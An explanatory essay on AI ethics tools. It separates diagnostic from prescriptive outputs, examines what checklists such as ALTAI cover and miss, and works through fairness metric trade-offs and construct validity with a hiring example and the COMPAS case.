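# Diagnostic and Prescriptive Tools in AI Ethics: What Checklists and Assessments Can and Cannot Establish

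## What AI ethics tools are, and how diagnosis differs from prescription

AI ethics tools are checklists, questionnaires, templates, software packages and procedures that help people deal with ethical problems in building or using an AI system. A tool may be a list of questions about consent and privacy for a development team to work through, or a program that compares a model's decisions about men with its decisions about women. Many researchers call them "responsible AI tools". *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (2024) places them between high-level ethical principles and fairness metrics, the formulas that compare a system's results across groups.

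The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich democracies, keeps a public catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. In *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools*, Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2026) found 938 entries in the catalogue as of July 2025. An entry doesn't show that anyone uses the tool.

Some of these tools produce a finding, such as a gap between two groups or a risk level, while others produce an instruction. People who complete either kind of assessment can easily believe they have established more than they have, usually because they are confused about which kind of output they have.

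### From principles to tools

The tools followed a wave of principles, which Ayling and Chapman (2021), in *Putting AI ethics to work*, date to 2016–2019. Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019), in *From What to How*, cite a count of more than 70 documents in three years, from companies such as Google and IBM, governments and academic groups. The documents overlapped heavily. In May 2019 the OECD's 36 members and six other countries adopted a common standard, and three days later the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, backed by the Chinese science ministry, released 15 similar principles. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena reviewed 84 such documents in 2019 and found no principle common to all of them, but transparency, fairness, avoidance of harm, responsibility and privacy each appeared in more than half.

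An engineer who accepts that a system should be fair still has to decide which data to collect, whose results to compare, and what to change if they differ. Morley and colleagues cite Hagendorff's observation that almost all AI ethics guidelines implied that technical solutions existed, but very few explained any. They also cite a finding that 79% of tech workers wanted practical resources to help with ethical questions. They describe the problem as a gap between the "what" and the "how" of AI ethics. To find methods for the "how", they reviewed 425 sources and sorted the methods they found into a grid of five principles and seven stages of development, from the business case to monitoring after launch.

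To put anything in the grid, they first had to break each principle into requirements, an approach they took from the European Commission's expert group on AI. Under "justice", for example, they placed avoiding unfair bias, designing for accessibility, making the system open to audit, and having a redress mechanism. This step makes a tool possible, because a question or test can check for a redress mechanism but not for "justice" as a whole. Morley and colleagues acknowledge that someone could run the same exercise with different principles and requirements, so a tool depends on which ones its makers chose.

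Seven years and several hundred tools later, the gap between principles and practice remains. Papademas and colleagues call it a "chasm", and *Beyond Model Readiness* (2026) describes the difficulty of translating principles into operations as persistent.

### The main kinds of tool

The number of tools depends on what counts as one. Ayling and Chapman collected 169 documents on AI ethics up to the end of 2020 and judged that only 39 offered something an organisation could apply. *Evaluation of AI Ethics Tools in Language Models* (Silva, Moreira and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 213 tools in a search that ran to July 2023. These counts and the OECD's use different criteria, so they don't measure growth, though the number of tools has almost certainly increased. Most of the tools belong to one of five kinds, or combine several.

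The simplest AI ethics tool is the checklist, a fixed list of questions to answer or items to tick. A well-known example is ALTAI, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, which the European Commission's expert group published in 2020. Silva and colleagues give examples of questions that tools include for different stages of a project, such as whether people consented to the collection of their data (design stage) and whether the system performed differently for any group (testing stage).

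An impact assessment is a structured written account of whom a system may affect and how. Teams usually prepare one before anyone uses the system. One example, cited in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), is Microsoft's Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template, which guides reviews before a product is deployed. Ayling and Chapman trace the form to American environmental law of 1969–70 and the impact statements that became part of planning for dams and roads.

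Documentation templates set out what the makers of a dataset or model should write down about it. A Model Card is a short document that accompanies a trained model. According to *E-LENS* (2025), it reports how the model performed on benchmarks under various conditions, how the developers ran those evaluations, and in what context people should use the model. Datasheets for Datasets is a similar template for datasets.

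Fairness software works on the system itself. Aequitas, an open-source toolkit, tests a model for bias by comparing its results across groups. Other toolkits can also alter the training data to reduce a disparity, which their makers call "debiasing".

Finally, an audit is an assessment against stated criteria by someone other than the system's builders. Ayling and Chapman take the steps from finance: plan the work, identify the risks, design the tests, gather evidence sceptically, and report an opinion. Auditors can come from inside the company. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji et al., 2020) proposes giving the job to a dedicated team of employees who have full access to the data but did not build the system.

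The types of tool overlap. An auditor may work from a checklist and may use a Model Card as part of the evidence. Ayling and Chapman found that people used "audit" and "impact assessment" loosely and sometimes interchangeably, so for their own coding they defined an impact assessment as predicting effects and an audit as examining activity already under way. A tool's name is therefore a poor guide to what it produces.

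### A finding or an instruction

The terms "diagnostic" and "prescriptive" come from Morley, Elhalal and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics as a Service*, a follow-up to the 2019 review. They write that many existing tools are "'diagnostic' but not 'prescriptive'". For example, a tool might identify whether a dataset is biased but give AI practitioners very little help in overcoming the bias. Citing Fazelpour and Lipton, they add that such tools do not by themselves make clear who is responsible for putting an injustice right.

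The passage illustrates "diagnostic" and "prescriptive" more than it defines them. The terms are best read as describing a tool's output. A diagnostic tool produces a finding, such as a possible harm, a disparity, or a risk level, while a prescriptive tool produces an instruction.

To illustrate the difference, suppose a company receives more job applications than its recruiters can read. It installs a system, trained on its past hiring decisions, that scores each CV and forwards the highest-scoring ones to a recruiter. In one round, 600 men and 400 women apply. The system forwards 180 of the men (30%) and 72 of the women (18%).

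Fairness software run on these results would produce the two percentages and the 12-point gap between them. A checklist might ask, "Have you compared the system's results for men and women?", and a team that had not would have to answer no. Both outputs are diagnostic. Neither specifies what the team should do next, although the checklist answer implies that it should make the comparison. A prescriptive tool would recommend an action, such as retraining the system without the information on career breaks, having a recruiter read every CV that the system rejects, or stopping use of the system until the gap is below some limit.

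The finding does not establish what should be done, because the 12 points could have several causes. Past recruiters may have favoured men, and the system may have learned to do the same. The scoring may penalise career breaks. The men who applied in this round may have had more of the relevant experience. Gilbert, Brożek and Brożek (2023), in *Beyond Bias and Compliance*, make the same point about a diagnostic tool that reveals a social media algorithm recommending inappropriate content. Creators may have learned to game the algorithm, the algorithm may be failing to recognise certain material, or the human moderators may be unable to do their job properly, and the finding alone is not enough to tell which. Their paper is a start-up's white paper, written to sell an alternative, but the example is sound regardless.

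### Tools that do both

Many tools both diagnose and prescribe. Under Silva and colleagues' definition, AI ethics tools identify potential ethical issues "and, in some cases, propose strategies for mitigating these problems". A fairness toolkit that measures a disparity and then alters the training data does both. *E-LENS* describes Method Cards, which are related to Model Cards, as mixing descriptive and prescriptive elements to guide developers in using a machine learning method properly. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes a 2022 audit procedure by Floridi and colleagues that is meant to correct a system's unethical behaviour as well as examine it.

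The framework that Morley and colleagues use as their own illustration shows how such a mixture works from the inside. It comes from Digital Catapult, a British organisation that helps companies adopt new digital technology, whose ethics committee released the first version in September 2018 for AI start-ups. It has four levels:

1. Five broad principles: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy, justice and explicability.
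2. Seven plainer interpretations of them, such as "Use data responsibly" and "Be worthy of trust".
3. Questions for discussion under each interpretation.
4. Practical instruments, including Python libraries for detecting bias in data.

The makers of the hiring system could trace one concern through all four levels. The principle of non-maleficence leads to using data responsibly, and then to a question about whether the team has examined, understood and documented potential biases in the data and has a plan to mitigate them. The question is relevant because this company's data are its own past hiring decisions. The team has to discuss it and answer with a judgement in words, whereas a bias-detection library, at the bottom level, produces numbers. The question doesn't supply a mitigation plan, and a yes records only that a plan exists, not whether it is any good.

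Much of Digital Catapult's *AI Ethics Framework* (2021) is deliberately open-ended. According to its instructions, not every question will be relevant and many "will not have an immediate or clear answer". The more definite advice seems to come from consultations in which start-ups go through the framework with members of the ethics board. Digital Catapult's *Unveiling the commercial value of the responsible use of AI* (2021) sets out the roadmap of recommendations from one such collaboration, with a company called Loomi. Some were for the next month, some for the next quarter, some for before a soft launch or a change of business model, and some were to be repeated every six months. These recommendations are prescriptive, even though the best-known part of the process that produced them is a list of questions.

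Morley and colleagues disclose in the preprint that Floridi chaired the ethics board, that three other co-authors were Digital Catapult employees at the time of writing, and that the organisation paid for part of Morley's work. Despite these ties, they call tools of this type "at best, a partial solution".

### Who applies the tool, and who has to

Two other differences between tools are easy to confuse with this one, and the first is who applies the tool. According to *Can AI be Auditable?*, both developers checking their own work and independent auditors can use ALTAI. The questions are the same in either case, but how far an outsider should trust the answers depends on who gives them. In practice, self-assessment is much more common than independent auditing. Dotan (2021), in a summary of *Putting AI ethics to work*, reports that nearly all of the 39 tools were for internal use only, generally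 with no requirement to publish the results.

Whether a tool is diagnostic or prescriptive does not depend on whether anyone has to use it or follow its results. The EU AI Act legally requires some assessments, while most checklists are voluntary. A required assessment can still be diagnostic if it only reports a finding, and a consultant's recommendation is prescriptive even if the company is free to ignore it.

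This confusion is easy to fall into because Morley and colleagues used "prescriptive" in two ways. In 2019 they hoped their grid would help developers move away from a prescriptive approach, by which they meant design that removes choices. For example, a speed bump slows an ambulance along with everyone else, whereas a speed camera leaves a driver free to speed in an emergency and pay the fine. In 2021 they complained that tools were not prescriptive, meaning that practitioners got too little help with what to do. The two positions are compatible, since a tool can recommend a definite action and still leave the decision to the team. But they are in tension, and Morley and colleagues also concluded in 2021 that almost all existing tools are either too flexible or too strict.

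### Five claims that an assessment might support

Suppose the company with the hiring system has now completed an assessment, and a manager is holding the result. There are at least five things that the manager might take it to establish:

1. *The team considered the issue.* Somebody thought about whether the system treats men and women differently.
2. *A problem is present.* The system does treat them differently, in a way that matters ethically.
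3. *No problem is present.* The system is free of the fault that the team looked for.
4. *This action is the right one.* Retraining the system without the career-break information, for instance, is what the company ought to do.
5. *The outcome is ethically acceptable.* With that done, it is all right to let the system decide whose CV a recruiter reads.

A tick beside the question about comparing results supports the claim that the team considered the issue, provided the team answered honestly. The tick would be just as accurate if the team had found the 12-point gap and done nothing about it. The gap itself is better evidence of a problem, but only if one also judges that fairness requires equal rates here. An instruction to retrain the system depends on a further view about what caused the gap. Even if retraining closed the gap, the system could still turn away well-qualified people of both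 sexes for reasons that nobody could defend to them.

Each inference from one of these claims to another needs its own support. The following sections test those inferences, starting with the questions on the checklist.

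## What checklist questions cover and what they miss

A completed checklist can show that a team considered an issue only if an item on the list led the team to it, so it matters where the questions come from. Checklist makers usually choose some principles, break each into requirements, and write questions about each requirement.

### How a principle becomes a question

*The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, by the High-Level Expert Group on AI (2020), is a good example because the group recorded how it developed the list. ALTAI has seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. The group published these with a first version of the questions in April 2019, and revised the questions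 after a pilot in the second half of that year. The pilot included fifty in-depth interviews with companies and two public questionnaires. Silva and colleagues count 142 questions in the final list.

The principle of respect for human autonomy, for example, leads to the requirement of human agency and oversight. One question under that requirement is "Could the AI system affect human autonomy by generating over-reliance by end-users?" A follow-up question is whether the organisation has procedures to prevent this.

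In the hiring example, the end-users are the recruiters, and over-reliance would mean trusting the score instead of reading the CV. The company could train its recruiters not to do this and then truthfully answer that it has a procedure. But recruiters see only the 252 applications that the system forwarded out of 1,000, so training them does not help an applicant whom the system wrongly rejected. A different item on the list is more likely to expose this problem. The team must state what kind of human oversight the system has, and one of the options is that a human can intervene in every decision, which is not true for the 748 rejected applicants.

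Another question is whether the team assessed if there were "groups who might be disproportionately affected by the outcomes", but it doesn't name the groups. A team that thinks of sex will compare men with women and find the 12-point gap. But if the system penalises career breaks, it also harms men who took one, and the team will find that out only if somebody thinks to sort applicants by career break. ALTAI's introduction names some grounds of discrimination, such as sex, age and disability, but not career breaks, though the document describes the list as non-exhaustive.

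A third question is "Did you consider other definitions of fairness before choosing this one?" The company might define fairness as forwarding men and women at equal rates, or at equal rates when they have similar experience. ALTAI leaves that choice to the team. Many of ALTAI's questions begin with "Did you", and the answers to these mostly describe the team's work rather than the system's behaviour.

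Some makers build their checklists from existing ones. In *Responsible AI Question Bank*, Lee, Perera and colleagues (2024) extracted 382 questions from five frameworks, including ALTAI, which they chose partly because they were well known. They merged overlapping questions to get 293 and sorted them under Australia's eight AI ethics principles. After a later revision, which drew on the EU AI Act and an international standard for managing AI, the bank had 245 questions. They wrote some detailed questions themselves and used feedback from project teams, but an issue that all five frameworks left out could easily be missing from the bank too.

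Anyone who uses the bank makes a second selection from it. For interviews with eight AI projects in 2023, Lee and colleagues picked three to five questions per principle and tailored them to the project. That comes to 24 to 40 of the 293 questions, so whoever picked them had a lot of influence over which issues came up.

### Covering a harm without bringing it to mind

The question about disproportionately affected groups covers people with career breaks, in that a fully informed team would have to mention them, but a real team might not think of them. This distinction helps in interpreting the study by Silva and colleagues, who tried out AI ethics tools with developers of Portuguese language models.

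The researchers narrowed their 213 tools to those that suited a finished language model, addressed at least three ethical principles, and consisted of questions that developers could answer on their own. Eight tools remained, and they had time for four: Model Cards, ALTAI, FactSheets (a questionnaire that produces a public description of an AI service) and Microsoft's Harms Modeling, in which developers rate a long list of possible harms for severity, scale, probability and frequency. In 35 sessions of about an hour each, the researchers read the questions aloud and the developers answered. The researchers later extended their list to 288 tools, up to March 2025, but did not test the additions.

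Only the pilot used all four tools. It involved three developers of a model called CAPIVARA, all from the same research group as their interviewers. Afterwards, each developer chose the tool that had best addressed each of 24 risks, or "none". An existing catalogue of language-model harms supplied 21 of the risks, and the researchers added three: poor representation of Brazilian culture and society, poor representation of Portuguese speakers' culture and society, and low performance in Portuguese. Two of the three developers said that no tool had addressed either of the representation harms. Two of the three also said this about several malicious uses, including fraud and cheaper disinformation campaigns, so the gaps were not only about language.

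The main study involved 11 developers of four other models, ten of whom completed the final questionnaire. It used only Model Cards and Harms Modeling, which had scored best in the pilot. This time, seven of the ten said that one of the two tools had addressed the representation harms. This is hard to reconcile with the statement in the paper's abstract that the tools did not help to identify negative impacts specific to Portuguese. That statement matches the results of the pilot, which had three respondents, much more closely.

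Silva and colleagues noticed during the interviews that the tools had no questions about multilingual performance, accents, slang or regional expressions. This finding is more reliable than the opinions of ten people, because anyone can check it by reading the tools. It is also compatible with seven of the ten saying that a tool had addressed the harms. A Model Card has a broad field for "ethical considerations", where developers can record problems they already know about. The final questionnaire also named each harm, and it is easier to match a named harm to a tool in hindsight than to notice the harm in the first place.

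The questions are probably missing because the makers wrote these tools for AI in general. One developer felt that Harms Modeling ended up evaluating "the technology rather than the models themselves", and another struggled to find something that fit. The Portuguese harms, however, have specific causes. According to Silva and colleagues, most specialised Portuguese models were trained on text translated from English, so they can pick up translation errors and the outlook of the English sources. A general question about biased data covers this problem, but developers would have to know how the Portuguese text was produced in order to think of it.

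The tools did better on general harms. All ten developers said Harms Modeling had best addressed toxic language, and nine said the same for stereotypes and discrimination. Eight thought the final Harms Modeling document revealed more ethical considerations than the Model Card did. Yet eight would rather use Model Cards again, which has 25 fields to fill in, compared with 94 in Harms Modeling. ALTAI came last in the pilot, with an average score of 2 out of 5. The developers did not know some of its terms, and its glossary did not always help.

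### Subjects and people that the lists leave out

Portegies, Hajri and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding AI ethics*, analysed the content of a much larger set of tools, 87 in all, to look for gaps. They found that the tools emphasised some ethical principles far more than others. Most treated ethics as a matter of the technology, or of the technology together with its users, and only a few took a societal approach.

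Toolmakers start from principles that published guidelines cover unevenly. Of the 84 guidelines that Jobin, Ienca and Vayena reviewed, 87% mentioned transparency and 81% justice and fairness, but only 15% mentioned dignity and 7% solidarity, according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. A toolmaker who starts from the most common principles will therefore write questions about transparency but may write none about solidarity. These percentages don't reliably show which principles matter most, because they reflect what institutions chose to publish, and the review included documents in only five European languages, which did not include Portuguese.

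To see what a societal approach could add, suppose that most of the large employers in a city buy the same CV-screening system. An applicant with a low score gets rejected nearly everywhere. Each employer's figures could look the same as before, because the harm comes from all the employers making the same mistake about the same people. This case would fall under ALTAI's question on whether the system could harm "society at large or democracy", but to recognise it, a team at one company would have to know what the other employers were using.

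People outside the company might notice such a harm sooner, particularly the applicants who keep getting rejected. Toolmakers have long recommended involving outsiders. In *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2023) studied 27 toolkits collected in 2021, 16 of them from technology companies. The toolkits commonly included calls to involve a wide range of people, but few included guidance on how to do it. For example, the stakeholders in Harms Modeling include "marginalized populations", and Google described Model Cards as being for both experts and non-experts, but neither came with instructions for finding or engaging with the relevant people.

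The toolkits mainly supported technical work. Eleven of the 27 included open-source code, and many fitted into software that machine learning engineers already used, which makes them hard for anyone else to contribute to. One exception was the Algorithmic Equity Toolkit, which gives community groups questions to ask officials and vendors. Wong and colleagues picked the toolkits for variety, so the proportions don't describe toolkits in general. Some may also have improved since 2021.

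ALTAI has the same weakness. The only question in its subsection on stakeholder participation is whether the team considered a mechanism for including the widest range of stakeholders. The hiring company could discuss interviewing rejected applicants, decide against it, and answer yes.

### Four frameworks on one product

Differences between lists would matter less if they all raised roughly the same concerns. In *No such thing as one-size-fits-all in AI ethics frameworks*, Qiang, Rhim and Moon (2023) tested four of them on a single product, software that a Montréal startup with about 25 employees was developing to help doctors choose treatments for patients with depression. Patients answer questionnaires on a phone, and the doctor sees a set of treatment options with an estimated probability of recovery for each. The researchers interviewed six people from the company and six potential users,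 and read the company's documents. One researcher, guided by a more experienced colleague, then applied all four frameworks to this material.

| Framework | Maker | Time taken | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight into AI Ethics Toolkit | Open Roboethics Institute, a non-profit | 20 hours | Profiles of stakeholders, conflicts between their values, and a roadmap |
| Guidelines for Trustworthy AI (2019), with the predecessor of ALTAI | The European Commission's expert group | 9 hours | Answers to a list of questions, mostly yes or no |
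| Ethics and Algorithms Toolkit | San Francisco's data science team | 4 hours | Risk levels in six areas |
| Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Government of Canada | 1.5 hours | Scores and an impact level, with the requirements for that level |

To answer the European and Canadian checklists, the researcher mostly consulted the company's software developers and written policies. The other two frameworks had more open-ended questions, which led to conversations with people inside and outside the company and to conflicts between what different groups wanted. Qiang and colleagues thought some of the yes/no questions defeated their own purpose. For example, the company could answer just "yes" when asked whether it had ensured that the system's social impacts "are well understood", which tells the reader almost nothing.

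The study did not examine the algorithm or its data, so it can't show which framework came closest to the product's real problems. The company's representatives said the results as a whole reflected some of their earlier internal discussions.

The frameworks' advice also conflicted with medical practice or regulation in two places. The European guidelines recommend explaining the system's choices in a way that all users can understand. The company considered this inappropriate for patients, because a patient who saw the full set of treatment results without a doctor's interpretation, and disagreed with the doctor, might obtain a different drug illegally. The second conflict was with regulators. They thought that giving potential users a satisfactory explanation of the algorithm during trials before the product's release would interfere with a double-blind study, in which neither patients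 nor doctors know who is getting which treatment. The company followed the regulators, because the law was clearer than the ethics and the penalties were harsher.

Both accounts come from two company representatives in a one-hour discussion, and a company may have its own reasons for disclosing less. But if the accounts are even roughly right, a general checklist can miss a local problem or, worse, lead a company to do the wrong thing, because many checklist questions have an obvious "good" answer that is wrong in some settings.

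### General lists, specific lists and reminders

Qiang and colleagues conclude that particular industries need their own frameworks. One for treatment software could ask whether patients see the recommendations before their doctor does. That question would be useless to the hiring company, which needs one about career breaks, and neither would help much with a Portuguese language model. Questions tailored to one kind of system are useful for fewer others. Someone with the right knowledge therefore has to write and update a separate list for each field, and perhaps for each language in the case of language models.

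Putting all the specific questions into one long list doesn't solve this, because developers already complained that much of Harms Modeling did not apply to them. Tailoring the list, as Lee and colleagues did with their question bank, keeps it short, but whoever tailors it has to know which local harms to look for. Hladikova, Wang and Martinho (2025), in *The Third Moment of AI Ethics*, designed their tool with industry practitioners in response to complaints about abstract language and too little practical guidance. This should produce questions that developers understand, but it is less likely to turn up harms that practitioners have never come across.

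A more promising approach, which the startup's representatives suggested and Qiang and colleagues endorse, is to begin with an open-ended process and turn the issues found in the system into a short checklist for regular use. However, the most thorough of the four frameworks took 20 hours, and many startups can't afford the consultation it requires. The process also has to include the right people. The six potential users in this study were healthy adults, because the researchers had no clinical training and decided, after consulting their university's ethics board, not to interview patients with depression. They acknowledge that patients might have raised other issues.

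Defenders of general lists can reply that a checklist is meant as a reminder, not an inventory of every risk. This is a fair description of ALTAI, which the High-Level Expert Group on AI calls an "initial approach". The group invites organisations to add or leave out questions to suit their sector, and does not guarantee that a system assessed with ALTAI meets the seven requirements. On this view, the hiring company is responsible for adding the question about career breaks. The study of Portuguese models gives the reply some support. None of the ten developers in the main study had assessed the ethics of their model before. Two of the three in the pilot had, but they had been concerned with only two issues, and they said the tools led them to other important ones.

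The reply answers the complaint that general lists are incomplete, because any list would be. But a reminder works only on people who already know, at least vaguely, about the problem. A broad question about exclusion may well make a Brazilian developer think of Brazilian Portuguese, but it can't remind a hiring team of career breaks if the team has never heard of anyone losing a job over one. The High-Level Expert Group on AI recommends that a multidisciplinary team complete ALTAI, possibly with members from outside the organisation. Its examples are designers and developers, data scientists, procurement officers, front-end staff, compliance officers and managers, none of whom are included as people the system makes decisions about.

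## How a fairness measurement depends on the measure chosen

Fairness software works from a record of what the system decided, so it relies less than a checklist does on a team thinking of the right problem. But somebody has to configure it, and different configurations can produce opposite findings from the same record.

### From a record to a finding

The user of a toolkit such as Aequitas chooses which groups to compare, such as men and women, and which outcome to count, such as whether the system forwarded an applicant's CV. The user then picks a fairness metric. The software computes the metric for each group and flags a disparity if the difference or ratio between the groups crosses a threshold.

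The best-known threshold is the "four-fifths rule" in American employment regulation. It compares selection rates, meaning the share of each group's applicants whom the employer selects. If the rate for any race, sex or ethnic group is below 80% of the highest group's rate, the difference generally counts as a sign of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). The hiring company's system forwarded 30% of the men and 18% of the women, a ratio of 0.6, which is well below the threshold of 0.8. New York City's rules for automated hiring tools also use ratios of selection rates.

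Even with a metric this simple, the result depends on how the user sets it up. The same system rejected 70% of the men and 82% of the women, and the ratio of those two rates is 0.85, which looks much less alarming. When there are few applicants, a single decision can also change the result. If ten men and ten women apply and the system forwards five men and three women, the ratio is 0.6, but forwarding one more woman would raise it to 0.8, which is enough to pass.

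The legal standing of the four-fifths rule is now in doubt. The rule is part of guidelines from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, the main US law against discrimination at work. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how Title VII's adverse impact requirements may apply to AI selection tools. But in an opinion of 9 June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's interpretations, including these guidelines, "embrace an unconstitutional reading of Title VII". According to *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, the opinion lacks the force of law, and employers can still be liable for practices that unintentionally disadvantage a group. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has sent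 the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old guidelines on unintentional discrimination in hiring.

### Four metrics for the same applicants

The selection rate does not depend on who was qualified. Suppose that in a later round the company compares two groups of 400 applicants, Group A and Group B. Its recruiters read all 800 CVs and mark 200 applicants in Group A and 100 in Group B as qualified, and the rest as unqualified. The system, which has no access to these marks, selects 160 qualified and 20 unqualified applicants from Group A, and 80 qualified and 30 unqualified applicants from Group B.

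| Metric | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | selected ÷ all applicants | 180 ÷ 400 = 45% | 110 ÷ 400 = 27.5% |
| True positive rate | qualified and selected ÷ all qualified | 160 ÷ 200 = 80% | 80 ÷ 100 = 80% |
| False positive rate | unqualified and selected ÷ all unqualified | 20 ÷ 200 = 10% | 30 ÷ 300 = 10% |
| Precision | qualified and selected ÷ all selected | 160 ÷ 180 = 89% | 80 ÷ 110 = 73% |

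If the user compared selection rates, the software would flag a disparity, because Group B's rate is 0.61 times Group A's. If the user compared error rates (the true and false positive rates together), it would report no disparity, because in both groups a qualified applicant has an 80% chance of being selected and an unqualified one has a 10% chance. If the user compared precision, it would flag a disparity again, because 27% of the people selected from Group B are unqualified, compared with 11% from Group A.

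The two disparities also call for opposite changes. The system selects too few people from Group B if judged by selection rate, but if anything selects them too readily if judged by precision. Recruiters who notice the lower precision may start to trust its recommendations of Group B applicants less. Suppose the company fixed the precision gap by having the system select only 10 unqualified applicants from Group B instead of 30. Precision would then be 89% in both groups, but Group B's selection rate would fall to 22.5%, and the ratio of selection rates would drop from 0.61 to 0.5.

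### Why the metrics cannot all be equal

This conflict became public in 2016 over COMPAS, a commercial system that scores American criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was just as likely to be correct for Black defendants as for white ones. ProPublica was comparing false positive rates, while Northpointe was comparing precision. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both findings could be true and that equal precision made some imbalance in the error rates unavoidable.

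The proof is short, and it works equally well for job applicants. Take a group of *N* applicants, and let *p* be its base rate, the share who are qualified. The group has *pN* qualified applicants. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of these whom the system rejects, so the system selects (1 − FNR)*pN* of them. Precision, or positive predictive value (PPV), determines how many unqualified applicants the system selects for each qualified one: (1 − PPV)/PPV. In Group A this is 20/160, or one for every eight. Multiplying the two expressions gives the number of unqualified applicants selected, and dividing that by the group's (1 − *p*)*N* unqualified applicants gives the false positive rate (FPR):

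$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

For Group A, the three factors are 1, 0.125 and 0.8. For Group B, they are 1/3, 0.375 and 0.8. Multiplying the three factors gives 0.1 for each group, which is the false positive rate in the table.

The first factor depends only on the base rate, so if two groups have different base rates, at least one of the other three quantities must also differ. For example, to give Group B the same precision and false positive rate as Group A, the system would have to select 30 unqualified applicants from Group B and eight times as many qualified ones, or 240, but Group B has only 100 qualified applicants. The exceptions are extreme cases in which the system never selects an unqualified applicant or never selects a qualified one.

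Equal selection rates conflict with equal error rates for a similar reason. If *p* is a group's base rate, its selection rate is *p* times its true positive rate plus (1 − *p*) times its false positive rate. When both error rates are equal across groups, the gap in selection rates is the difference in base rates multiplied by the difference between the true and false positive rates. Here that is 0.25 × 0.7, or 17.5 percentage points, which is the gap between 45% and 27.5%. The gap could disappear only if the base rates were equal, or if the system selected unqualified applicants as often as qualified ones, which would make it useless.

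Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for the many systems that produce a score instead of a yes or no. It concerns three conditions. The first is calibration, which means, for example, that among people with a score of 70%, about 70% of each group should have the property being predicted. The second is that the average score of people who have the property should be the same in each group, and the third is that the average score of people who lack it should also be the same in each group. All three conditions can hold together only if the property is equally common in each group or the system predicts perfectly. Coming close to meeting all three requires coming close to one of those cases. The result holds however the scores are produced, so a panel of human recruiters scoring applicants would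 face the same trade-off.

Among the 6,150 COMPAS defendants whose data Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With these base rates, the identity implies that if precision and false negative rates were the same for both groups, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have to be about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants.

A company could easily use these theorems to excuse gaps that they do not make unavoidable. If the system had selected only 40 of Group B's 100 qualified applicants, the difference in base rates would not have forced that result, because equal error rates were achievable. The theorems show that when base rates differ, no system can pass every reasonable test of fairness, except in the special cases, so somebody has to decide which tests matter most.

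### What the label "qualified" measures

Three of the four metrics in the table depend on the recruiters' marks, and so do the base rates that make the metrics conflict. But being qualified is an abstract quality that no one can read directly off a CV. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, call such a quality a construct. People have to infer it from things they can observe, using assumptions that may be wrong. Construct validity is the degree to which the resulting measurement captures the intended concept.

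Suppose the recruiters mark people down for career breaks that have no bearing on the job, and many more people in Group B have taken such breaks. Of the 300 applicants in Group B whom the recruiters marked as unqualified, 60 were qualified, and the system selected 6 of them. Group B then had 160 qualified applicants, of whom the system selected 86, so its true positive rate was 54%, not 80%. If the marks for Group A were correct, there was a gap of 26 points between the groups that the original comparison did not show and the software could not detect.

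Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects. The right-hand column applies each to the recruiters' marks.

| Aspect | General question | Question about the marks |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the measurements look plausible? | Would an experienced manager agree with most of them? |
| Content validity | Do they cover the whole concept and nothing else? | Do they reflect ability to do the job, or also an unbroken career? |
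| Convergent validity | Do they agree with established measures of the same concept? | Do they agree with the results of a well-tested work trial? |
| Discriminant validity | Do they track some other concept? | Do they follow age or sex more closely than the job can explain? |
| Predictive validity | Do they predict related facts that did not go into them? | Do applicants marked as qualified do well once hired? |
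| Hypothesis validity | Do they support what people already know about the concept? | Do applicants with more relevant training get better marks? |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use them? | Who loses an interview because of them? |

Some of these checks are hard to carry out. The company can see how well people perform only if it hired them, so it learns little about the people it wrongly marked as unqualified. Agreement between measures can also mislead. Jacobs and Wallach point out that COMPAS scores would probably correlate with scores from other models that use arrests as a proxy for crimes, because all of them would share that fault. Similarly, the recruiters' marks might agree closely with the company's past hiring decisions only because both penalise career breaks.

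Mistakes of this kind have done harm. Jacobs and Wallach discuss a study by Obermeyer and colleagues of a model that American healthcare providers used to choose patients for extra care. The model used the cost of a patient's care to measure the patient's need for care. But Black patients had lower past costs than white patients with comparable needs, and only 18% of the patients it selected were Black. COMPAS has a similar weakness, because its documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, which counts false arrests and misses crimes that lead to no arrest. If arrests are a worse guide to crime for one group than for the other, the gap between 51% and 39% and the trade-off that follows from it are both partly the result of measurement error.

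The selection rate avoids this problem because it does not use the marks, so it is worth reporting whenever the label is suspect. However, it cannot distinguish a biased system from a round in which one group had fewer qualified applicants.

### Validity in tests of language models

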